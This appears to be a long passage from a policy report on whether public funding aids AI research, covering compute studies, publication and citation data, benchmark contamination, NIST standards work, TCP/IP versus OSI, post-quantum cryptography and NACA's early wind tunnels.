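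Publication may also be declining. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that the companies and universities in its sample published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. But in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves showing how well their successive models predict text, a basic measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data.

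Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what companies know that others do not. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Their model was

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

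The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the company effect captures what one developer does consistently better or worse than the rest. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which would lift the same score to about 67 per cent.

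Relative to small developers, DeepSeek's methods were equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's to having 60 times as much. This company effect also includes better data, help from larger models and skilled engineering, so not all of it comes from secret science. But it accounted for 14 per cent of the differences in scores across all the models, while shared progress accounted for 3 to 10 per cent, depending on the sample.

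### Ideas or computing power

If progress comes mainly from larger computers, public researchers have little to contribute at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the top of their sample. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, a far larger increase than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

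Kaplan, by contrast, attributes more recent growth in capability mainly to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The data in the first study end in March 2025, and its comparison of top models ends with GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large model that used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's others. Companies have since relied more on other ways to improve their models. Kaplan has access to Anthropic's internal records, so his account is probably the better guide to 2026, at least for that company.

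Kaplan's claim doesn't show that public research drove the improvement, because it covers algorithms of all kinds, and Anthropic may have developed most of its own and kept them secret. Better algorithms make ideas more valuable compared with chips, but companies can still own those ideas.

### Findings that hold only at large scale

A small experiment can greatly overstate or understate how useful a method will be in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this is. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and their value did not change as the models grew.

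The transformer was different. Compared with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the budgets of 2023 and estimated the following savings:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
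| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two savings depend on scale. Because savings multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where these two make up 88 per cent of the total. They concluded that developers with large budgets had gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets, and that researchers with little compute might fail to recognise an important discovery.

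The estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Leading models have hundreds of billions or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large models because their employers were building them. In that case, researchers with small computers might find methods that suit small models if more of them looked.

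Barnett's figures also complicate the pessimistic conclusion. The transformer is the most scale-dependent method in the study, yet its inventors tested it with about $90 of computing at the prices above. Its advantage grew with scale but was already visible on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of research that small laboratories could not have led. It replaced an earlier rule that was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much computing as those in the transformer paper.

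### Who publishes AI research

Academic researchers still write most published papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found 6,517 such papers among submissions to eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 4,851 had a senior author at a university or similar institution, and 1,425 had one at a company. The typical accepted paper used only four chips.

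Governments appear to support much of this work. Fewer than one in six papers identified the type of funder, but about 85 per cent of those that did had government money. The research also depends heavily on companies. Only 13 per cent of the papers concerned pretraining, while most of the rest adapted or examined existing models. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. If Meta had kept Llama private, many of these projects would have had to use a different model or study a different question.

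Papers from companies attract more attention. Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compares papers by source of funding instead of by employer. It covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies funded 10 per cent of them and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, while the rest named no funder. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those that named no funder.

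Gnewuch and Ruas's other headline results are less impressive. They report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 100 means that 100 papers have at least 100 citations each. The h-index rises more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours small groups, and the company-funded group was a fifth the size of the other. They say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the correlation they report is 0.133, which would account for less than 2 per cent.

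They describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. By the same measure, papers in the other two groups cited their own group even more. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by three months on average.

Whether academia or industry leads depends on the measure. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) looked at papers and patents on language processing and found that academic work was more novel. Joint projects with companies tended to resemble company research. But an earlier study summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industrial teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

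Citations would be a poor guide to who drives progress even if all these studies agreed. A secret method has no citations, however important it is. A company that publishes only its best work, or work that promotes its products, will have a high average number of citations per paper. Researchers also cite papers that introduce software or models they used, whether or not they learned anything from those papers. The studies are good evidence that academics remain active and that companies are influential, but they don't show how much either group contributes to the best models.

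### Cheaper models, cheaper experiments

The cost of a given AI capability is falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Scoring 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent. A laboratory with $10,000 could have put about 33,000 such questions to a model at the first price and 25 million at the second.

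Costs fall faster on some tasks than on others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a harder one. These figures measure the cost of running models, so the decline helps researchers who study how models behave more than those who want to train a new one.

Public researchers therefore get more for their money, but always with some delay. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A university can use them to study how models reason, make mistakes or respond to attacks, unless the behaviour first appears in the newest models.

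Secrecy could lengthen the delay. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up, and it assumes that better methods spread to everyone. According to the paper, catching up would slow considerably if leading companies kept more of their methods private, but would continue in the long run if some progress was still shared. Public research can therefore also help small developers by keeping published methods available when companies stop publishing theirs.

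### Questions that bring no company a return

Taufer and colleagues list unanswered basic questions, such as why models improve with scale, how to learn from limited data and how to explain a model's decisions. Companies have strong reasons to work on most of these. Training on less data would save a developer a great deal of money, and it might lose customers if it could not prevent its models from behaving harmfully.

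Companies clearly gain less from research on the harm a product does after its release. Strauss and colleagues searched the papers in their sample for such subjects. On misinformation they found 53 academic papers and eight from companies, and on medical uses they found 53 and nine. Universities published more than twice as many papers as companies overall, but the gaps on these two subjects are much wider.

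Academics had not filled the gap, however. Only 6 per cent of the universities' papers covered any of the high-risk subjects, compared with 4 per cent of the companies'. Part of the reason is that companies hold the records of how people use their products, and more grants would not give researchers access to those records.

Charitable foundations are an alternative to company money besides public money. They paid for the study by Strauss and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues had support from foundations and Microsoft. Kealey expected charities to fund research that firms neglected, and to some extent they have. But both projects were too small to show that charities would replace government grants across the whole field.

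### The case for federal funding, and a reply

Taufer and colleagues argue that nobody can predict where the next important idea will come from, so the government should support many approaches, including some that companies see no way to profit from. A few companies control much of the computing power and employ many of the best researchers, and their commercial interests narrow the range of ideas that people try. Taufer and colleagues call for sustained grants for new kinds of AI, along with public computing programmes, but they do not ask the government to compete with industry.

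The argument for variety is sound, and the history of neural networks supports it. The paper's warning that progress will eventually stall without more fundamental research is less convincing, because it gives no date and companies' models have improved enormously since the paper appeared. In 2025 Taufer and colleagues could write that AI systems often failed at simple logic, but a year later such systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The CRA's members would also receive much of the money it recommends.

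A strong reply could start from Chesterman and Loy, who argue that universities cannot compete at the frontier of AI and should not try. They say universities should instead judge the quality of research, keep trustworthy records of where data and results came from, and check private companies' claims. One could add that a better design for AI models would now be worth billions of dollars to its owner, so companies have a strong incentive to look for one themselves. Early grants for neural networks therefore do not prove that the next design needs public money.

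This reply is persuasive about training very large models, but it concedes too much about other research. FlashAttention and AdamW were both inexpensive discoveries. If Kealey is right that people learn research mainly by doing it, universities that stopped making discoveries would also become worse at judging other people's. It would be better to fund discovery selectively, according to what each experiment requires.

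| Research question | Can public research lead? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to do the same computation faster | Often | Small tests can prove the gain, though methods for linking many chips need a large cluster |
| New model designs and training rules | At the start | A small test can reveal a promising idea, but only a large one can confirm it |
| How to divide a very large training budget | Rarely | The answer depends on scale, and companies need it anyway |
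| Why models behave as they do | Yes, with a delay | Open models are cheap to study, if companies keep releasing them |
| Effects on users and society | Yes, with access to data | Companies gain little from publishing the harm their products do |
| Large open datasets | Yes | Many developers benefit, so no single one can keep the gain |
| Famous mathematical problems | No longer reliably | Companies use them to test and advertise models, but explanation remains open |

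### The four questions for AI research

Public research supplied AI companies with methods they lacked in the 1980s and, for neural networks, as late as 2012. Today it mostly adds ideas to the many that companies already have. It contributed seven of Barnett's 36 innovations, which is useful but much smaller than the NIH's role in finding drug targets. Public research on social harm and open datasets provides more of what companies would otherwise lack.

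A company could have developed FlashAttention and kept it secret, at least for a while, so the case for public funding is weaker for work like this than for drug targets, although publishing it let every developer benefit. The case is strongest for work whose value a company can't capture at all, such as explaining a proof or measuring the harm a rival's product does.

Timing is less of an obstacle than one would expect from the history, because companies can adopt a finished AI method within months. But a grant for an unproven idea may still take decades to lead to a useful result, and nobody knows whether AI companies will need outside ideas by then, especially as their models take over more of the research.

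The necessary budget ranges from less than $100 of computing for some methods to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a study of scale, and costs nearly double each year. A cheap discovery can be more valuable when industry far outspends public research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by late 2026. A published method that saved 1 per cent of that spending would have been worth about $4 million to the company in 2023 and $400 million a year now.

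## Standards and measurement

An agreed standard, like a published method, becomes more valuable as the industry that uses it grows, so a small public budget should achieve more on standards than on most other work. The history of computer networks only partly supports this. In the 1980s the US government helped one network standard spread, then spent years promoting a rival that failed.

### Interoperability, measurement and safety

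An interoperability standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. One example is TCP/IP, the two protocols (sets of rules) that computers follow to exchange data over the internet. A measurement standard is an agreed reference or method that lets different parties compare their measurements, such as a piece of silicon with a certified electrical resistance. A safety requirement sets a level that a product must meet, such as a legal limit on sulphur in fuel.

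Safety requirements often depend on measurement standards, because a refinery and a regulator cannot agree on whether a fuel meets a sulphur limit if their instruments give different readings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, provides 29 reference materials for sulphur in fossil fuels. NIST has valued their benefit to industry at $441 million, or about $15 million each. It has considered applying that average to all its roughly 1,300 reference materials, which would imply a benefit of about $20 billion. The larger estimate is weak evidence, because few of the other materials are likely to serve an industry as large as fuel.

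### Why companies may not agree unaided

Companies can fail to agree on a standard even when all of them would gain from one. Suppose two computer makers connect their machines in different ways, and a common design would bring them $100 million a year in extra profit. If both adopt the first firm's design, it earns $70 million and its rival $30 million, because the first firm already has products to sell. If they adopt the rival's design, the shares reverse. Each firm would earn $40 million a year less under the other's design than under its own, so both may refuse to switch, and each year of delay costs them $100 million in total. A neutral design that gave them $50 million each might end the dispute, but neither firm wants to pay to develop something that helps its rival just as much.

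Judson French started NIST's semiconductor programme in 1955 with $10,000. French (1999) recalled in *The NIST Electronics and Electrical Engineering Laboratory* that leading chip makers argued over who would tell him what help they needed, and each wanted him to do the work its way. Their measurements of silicon's resistivity (how strongly it resists an electric current) differed by many times the acceptable margin, even within a single company.

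Industry representatives told French that only a method that destroyed the sample would be precise enough. He visited plants around the country and found that what people said in committees did not always match what happened in their laboratories. He thought companies let him in because NIST was not a contractor, a regulator or a competitor. His team then showed that a carefully defined method using an existing commercial instrument left the silicon intact and was ten times as precise as normal practice.

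Besides being neutral, a public body can work on a standard for years before anyone has a product to sell, and it can promise to buy products that follow the standard. But government agencies do not automatically agree with one another. According to the National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994), federally funded fusion scientists built a network with its own protocols, while space scientists and particle physicists used networks based on DECnet, a computer company's design.

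### How TCP/IP spread

By the mid-1970s ARPA was supporting several kinds of packet network, including one that used radio, and needed a way to link them. It funded work on new protocols at Stanford, the contractor BBN and University College London. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives every computer an address and every packet a common format, so a machine that joins two networks can forward packets without reading their contents. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end. It numbers the data, resends missing pieces and puts everything back in order. Engineers could therefore add a new kind of network without redesigning the existing ones.

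The ARPANET still used an older protocol, NCP. The internet engineer Jon Postel published the plan for replacing it, *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, in 1981. He announced that the Defense Department had adopted TCP/IP for all its packet networks and that new ones would use nothing else. He admitted that parts of the system would at first be less robust and efficient than its designers wanted.

Many sites were slow to prepare. In mid-1982 Postel, Vint Cerf and their colleagues switched off NCP for a full day, leaving only computers that used TCP/IP able to communicate, and that autumn they did it again for two days. The final switch came on 1 January 1983. Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol* reports that a few sites that had not converted stayed offline for as long as three months. The engineer Andy Malis wrote the code that enforced the change, according to his recollections in a message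 by Fidelman (2013), *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*. The code dropped any packet in the old format unless it came from a computer on a list of extensions.

The change was manageable because the network was small. It had only a few hundred computers at the time, according to the National Research Council. ARPA had also supported work at BBN and the University of California at Berkeley that helped put the new protocols into Unix, an operating system popular with universities and workstation makers. Many computer buyers therefore got TCP/IP without asking for it.

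The National Science Foundation (NSF) then extended the standard beyond defence research. In 1985 it hired Dennis Jennings to lead the creation of NSFNET, a publicly funded network for researchers. Living Internet's *NSFNET* credits him with deciding to open the network to all kinds of research, connect regional networks to it and use TCP/IP. Universities that wanted to reach the NSF's supercomputers therefore had a good reason to adopt TCP/IP too.

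Control of the standard gradually moved away from government. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) first met in January 1986 as a small group of government-funded researchers, and opened its meetings to equipment makers later that year. Anyone can now take part and propose a specification. The group doesn't hold formal votes, and one of its leaders, David Clark, described its method as "rough consensus and running code". The government paid for the first version and imposed it on its own network, but companies and volunteers could maintain it afterwards. By 1994 the internet had more than 2 million computers in 61 countries.

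### The failure of the rival standard

For much of this time the US government planned to replace TCP/IP with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a more comprehensive set of network standards that international committees had been developing since the late 1970s. Many American companies also preferred OSI.

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, did much of the work expected of a neutral public body. It ran a network on which competing companies could test their OSI products together, according to *The NBS in Action*, from History of Computer Communications. In 1986 it brought 19 government organisations together to write a purchasing specification, GOSIP. The Defense Department intended to make OSI its only mandatory set of protocols two years after GOSIP became a federal standard. Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, Britain and West Germany published similar specifications and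 joined a group to coordinate them. According to *GOSIP Overview*, every federal agency that bought new networking products or made major upgrades had to specify GOSIP from August 1990.

The mandate required agencies to buy products that barely existed. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit created to test and promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for its own office network in 1987 because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI. Network administrators also found that the mandate covered what agencies bought but not what they used, so many agencies kept running TCP/IP, according to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022). NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995) removed the requirement and allowed agencies to buy products that followed any open, voluntary standard, including the IETF's.

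| | TCP/IP on the ARPANET, 1983 | OSI in federal agencies, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Working software | About five years of prototypes | Few products on sale |
| Computers already using another standard | A few hundred | Hundreds of thousands on the internet |
| What the order covered | Use of the network | New purchases and major upgrades |
| Enforcement | The network dropped old packets | Agencies could keep using TCP/IP |

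Historians and engineers disagree about why OSI lost. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015), which honours the internet's pioneers, blames slow committees that produced a jumble of features, and contrasts them with the internet's open design and constant testing of real code. The historian Andrew Russell, whose 2014 chapter is titled *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, argues that OSI's procedures were in some respects more open than the internet's. According to the summary of his argument quoted in Crocker's *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026), the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department, while OSI had to satisfy many parties.

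Russell's account fits the events of 1983 better, because dropping other people's packets is not consensus. Openness mattered more later, when companies had to trust a standard they did not control. OSI also faced a competitor with a large head start, and might have lost even if its committees had worked faster.

OSI had the support of several governments and still failed, so government purchasing power was not enough to establish a standard. ARPA succeeded by paying for a working system, testing it for years and then requiring it on a Defense Department network. Without ARPA, companies would probably still have connected their networks eventually, but perhaps through a standard that one of them owned.

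### Measurement for chip makers

Economists have tried harder to put a value on measurement standards than on the internet, although standards attract less attention. As chip makers packed more transistors together, the material that insulated the wires between them began to limit a chip's speed. In the 1990s suppliers offered dozens of new "low-k" insulators, which interfere less with signals in nearby wires. Chip makers had no reliable way to compare them, and switching to the wrong one could waste tens of millions of dollars at a single factory.

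In 1998 SEMATECH, the chip industry's research consortium, asked outside laboratories to bid for measuring low-k materials, and it chose NIST. Over the next eight years NIST tested about 180 materials without knowing who had made each one, and SEMATECH sent summaries of the results to its members. For *Economic Analysis of NIST's Low-k Materials Characterization Research* (2008), Rowe, Gallaher and colleagues asked companies what they would have spent on research without these data.

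| | Amount, in 2008 dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of NIST's work | $3.3 million |
| Savings reported by the companies interviewed | $8.4 million |
| Savings extrapolated to the whole industry | $30.5 million |

With later sums discounted, the benefits to the companies interviewed were 2.5 times the cost, and those to the industry were about nine times the cost. Rowe and colleagues estimated that at least a dozen firms would otherwise have repeated some of the tests for two or three years, though most would have covered fewer than half as many materials. They counted only savings on research. Companies thought NIST had probably sped up the development of new insulators, but would not say that it had brought any into use sooner.

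The study is unusually careful for one paid for by the agency it evaluates, but it probably overstates how much depended on NIST. Many organisations and universities had bid for the contract, so without NIST, SEMATECH could have hired another bidder instead of leaving each company to do its own tests. NIST was cost-effective and could measure more of the requested properties than its rivals. The real gain was therefore NIST's advantage over the next-best laboratory, and nobody estimated it. SEMATECH also paid for part of the work, so the industry was hiring a good public laboratory as well as receiving public help.

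A broader study, *Economic Impact of Measurement in the Semiconductor Industry* (Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues, 2007), estimated that better measurement cost companies and research bodies $12.3 billion and would save $51.3 billion by 2011, mainly by reducing defective wafers. NIST spent $220.8 million of this, less than 2 per cent. The study does not show what share of the savings NIST caused, and more than half of the $51.3 billion was a forecast for the years after 2006.

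The best sign of NIST's influence is that Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Texas Instruments reported dropping their internal standards for measuring the lines on photomasks, the stencils used to print chips, and adopting NIST's. NIST says that its work cut the differences between companies' measurements tenfold. Each of these companies could afford its own measurement laboratory, but none could establish a common standard that its suppliers and rivals trusted.

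### AI companies write their own connection standards

AI companies have not needed such help with interoperability. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A program called a server sends an AI application a list of available tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. The application passes this list to the model, which can then request a tool, and the server returns the result.

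The benefit grows with the number of users. If ten AI applications each need to work with 50 tools, developers without a common protocol may have to write 500 separate connections. With a common protocol, they adapt each application and each tool once, for a total of 60 adaptations. OpenAI and Google announced support for the protocol within about five months. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that maintains shared software.

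Agreement came easily because the companies were not competing to sell the protocol. Every developer's models become more useful when more tools work with them, and Anthropic charged nothing for the design. The situation was like the earlier example of two computer makers, but with nearly equal shares whichever design they chose. A government programme would probably have taken longer and added little. Such a programme could still help with a standard that threatened one company's position, such as a common format for moving a customer's history from one AI assistant to another.

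### Why AI is harder to measure than silicon

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Like a measurement standard, a benchmark gives everyone the same test, but a model may do better on it because it saw the questions in training, which developers call contamination. A piece of silicon, by contrast, has the same resistivity however often a company measures it.

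Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model can answer 60 per cent of them without having been trained on the answers. If its training data contained the answers to 100 of the questions and it memorised them all, it will score (100 + 0.6 × 400) ÷ 500, or 68 per cent. A better model that was trained on none of the answers might score 65 per cent and appear worse. This contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from all over the internet, where people publish and discuss benchmark questions.

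Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023, and researchers published a harder version, MMLU-Pro, the following year. Once the best models approach 100 per cent, the remaining differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone can move a score of 97 per cent by more than a point in either direction, and mistakes in the answer key may affect the score as much as the model's own mistakes.

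Even a new and secret benchmark has no natural unit. A company can add two electrical resistances, but a model that scores 80 per cent is not twice as capable as one that scores 40 per cent. The score also depends on the model's instructions, the tools it can use and how much computing it may spend on each answer. A public body could usefully standardise these conditions, much as French's team defined exactly how to use a commercial instrument.

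### Public standards work on AI

NIST has begun to address contamination. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme separate from the model tests run by CAISSI, its AI testing and standards centre. Organisations supply the test data, and NIST keeps it from the developers whose models it evaluates (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). This reverses the arrangement for chip insulators, in which the tester did not know whose material it had. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

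Withheld data should make the scores more trustworthy, but models can still reach the maximum score, so NIST will have to keep finding new tasks. The programme is also starting slowly. NIST plans to accept very few additional tests and models in the first of its four phases and only a small number in the second. By the time a task is ready, a company that launches several models a year may have replaced the one that NIST tested. The first three tasks are probably more useful to laboratories and emergency services choosing a model than to anyone trying to measure progress at the frontier.

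NIST's other main contribution is its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. NIST is preparing a version for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The framework describes good practice but does not define a measurement or set a pass mark.

The European Union relies more heavily on standards, because its AI Act sets legal requirements in general terms. For example, the developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must make it suitably accurate and robust. Technical standards are meant to specify what that involves, and the law presumes that a company following the officially recognised ones meets the requirements they cover. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the EU has since postponed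 the duties for high-risk systems. As with OSI, committees are specifying in advance what products must do, but companies will have a legal duty to meet the Act's requirements, whereas with OSI they only had government customers to satisfy.

### NIST's standards for encryption

Cryptography gives better evidence of what a small public body can still do. Most encrypted internet connections have relied on RSA or elliptic curves, which are based on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them. In 2016 NIST invited researchers around the world to propose replacements. It then published the candidates and let others try to break them. It chose its first designs in 2022 and issued the final standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

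Companies began to follow NIST's choice before the standards were final. In May 2024 the video-call company Zoom introduced encryption based on Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM (The Hacker News, 2024). NIST could not force Zoom to do this, but Zoom needed a method that other experts had examined, and a common choice saves each company from judging dozens of designs itself.

The open process can also expose a weak design before anyone depends on it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model, running for a few hours on one server, had broken two test keys for HAWK, a signature design that NIST was still considering. A separate team used an OpenAI model to attack HAWK by a different method. No deployed system was affected (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, 2026).

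On 2 December 2026, three US security bodies disclosed more serious discoveries. AI companies had privately reported findings that affected some encryption already in use, though the security bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and breaks those of other countries, told operators of the most sensitive federal networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

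The next day NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch to them faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had found that Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography did not break those standards, and it also advised against delaying the switch.

Eight large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's guidance on the day it appeared. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. Companies that spend billions on research, and whose models had found the weaknesses, were adopting designs that a public laboratory had selected.

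NIST's handling of the news was less impressive. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, notes in the critique *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no vulnerable algorithm and did not seem to cover the private findings. The NSA had provided more technical information, but many cryptographers distrust the agency, and with reason. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number method from its recommendations after reports that the NSA had put a back door in it. NIST can lose its reputation for neutrality by appearing to speak for an agency that benefits from weak codes, and such a reputation is hard to rebuild.

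A widely used standard can also spread a weakness to many systems. Soghoian cites unconfirmed reports that the private findings concern P-256, an elliptic curve that NIST approved and much of the internet uses. CIRG advises NIST to standardise more designs, based on different kinds of mathematics, which would reduce this risk with some loss of efficiency.

### The four questions for standards

ARPA and the NSF supplied a tested internet protocol that no company owned and a network that required its use. NIST provided measurements that rival chip makers trusted, and later ran a public contest for encryption methods. AI companies can design their own connection protocols, but they lack a measure of capability that no developer has an incentive to inflate.

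A company could have sold its own network protocol and kept much of the gain, as computer makers tried to do, but rivals would have been reluctant to adopt a protocol it owned. A common measurement benefits a whole industry, and firms can sometimes pay for one together, as they did through SEMATECH. The case for public money is therefore strongest where buyers and the public also need to trust the result. AI benchmarks need that trust because a developer that pays for a test also wants to do well on it.

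TCP/IP took most of a decade to go from early research to compulsory use on the ARPANET, and the post-quantum standards took eight years. Both arrived in time because the problem stayed the same while engineers worked on it. An AI benchmark may be useful for only a year or two, so a public body would need to keep producing new tests instead of maintaining a single standard.

None of this required public spending close to industry's. The insulator tests cost $3.3 million over nine calendar years, and in 1995 NIST's entire electronics laboratory had a budget of $46 million and 322 staff. A shortage of skilled people limits this work more than a shortage of money for equipment. For example, NIST checks that encryption products follow its standards. An official told CyberScoop that it had reduced the queue of products awaiting checks despite recent staff losses, but would have done much better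 without those losses.

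## Shared research facilities, from wind tunnels to public computing

Developing a standard mainly takes skilled people, but some research also needs equipment that few companies can afford or keep in regular use. A shared research facility is equipment that many firms or researchers use to improve their own designs. Independent testing has a different purpose. An aircraft maker tests a model wing in a public wind tunnel to find a better design, and can discard a bad one, while an official tests a finished aircraft to decide whether it is safe to carry passengers.

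Public wind tunnels helped aircraft makers in the 1920s because they were better than anything the companies owned. A public chip-making service helped universities in the 1980s even though it relied on ordinary commercial factories. Public computing for AI could follow either example, but matching AI companies' best machines would cost far more than giving many researchers cheap access to ordinary ones.

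### A wind tunnel full of compressed air

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became part of NASA, opened its first wind tunnel at Langley, Virginia, in 1920. In a wind tunnel, a fan blows air past a stationary model while instruments measure the forces on it. The Langley tunnel was only five feet across, so engineers had to use models about a twentieth of full size. They soon found that the results did not carry over to real aircraft.

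The reason was a mismatch in the Reynolds number, which engineers use to compare flows at different scales:

Reynolds number = air density × speed × size ÷ viscosity

Air flows in the same pattern around a model and an aircraft of the same shape if the Reynolds number is the same for both. At the aircraft's flying speed in ordinary air, a one-twentieth scale model has a twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. Blowing the air 20 times as fast would make the numbers match, but for an aircraft that flies at 100 miles an hour this would take a wind of 2,000 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound, where air behaves quite differently.

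In 1921 Max Munk, a German engineer on NACA's staff, proposed compressing the air in a wind tunnel. Air at 20 times normal pressure is about 20 times as dense but hardly more viscous, so a small model tested at ordinary speed can match the Reynolds number of a full-size aircraft. The variable-density tunnel, built inside a pressurised tank, began operating in October 1922.

The new tunnel helped correct a mistake in wing design. In the older tunnels, air broke away early from thick wings, which made them look worse than they were. Designers had therefore preferred thin, strongly curved wings that needed struts and wires to hold them up. A history of the laboratory published by NASA describes how the staff then tested families of wing shapes and, in 1933, issued a report on 78 of them. Each had a four-digit code describing its shape. Wing section 2415, for example, had a maximum curve of 2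 per cent of the wing's width from front to back, located four-tenths of the way back from the front edge, and a thickness of 15 per cent of that width. Designers could choose a wing from the report, and the makers of the DC-3 airliner and the B-17 bomber did so.

NACA sent its technical reports to companies free of charge and generally gave all of them the findings at the same time. A company that wanted a private test could hire an idle tunnel for twice what the test cost NACA. The agency's whole budget stayed below $1 million a year for most of the 1920s.

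The tunnel had a serious flaw, which Langley's chief physicist had warned about in 1921: its air was full of small eddies. Later tests on full-size wings showed that the tunnel had exaggerated how much drag increased with thickness, which mattered to anyone choosing how thick to make the inner part of a wing. The staff corrected for the eddies by multiplying the Reynolds number by 2.6, a figure with little evidence behind it. The tunnel was still a cheap way to compare wings, and for most of the decade no other laboratory could do better.

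Somebody would probably have built such a tunnel without NACA. Wladimir Margoulis, who worked in NACA's Paris office, had already suggested filling a tunnel with carbon dioxide to get a similar effect, and the British government's laboratory later built a compressed-air tunnel. But both were also public efforts. A company that paid for the 78 wing tests would have had good reason to keep the results from its rivals.

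### The engine cowling and its reputation

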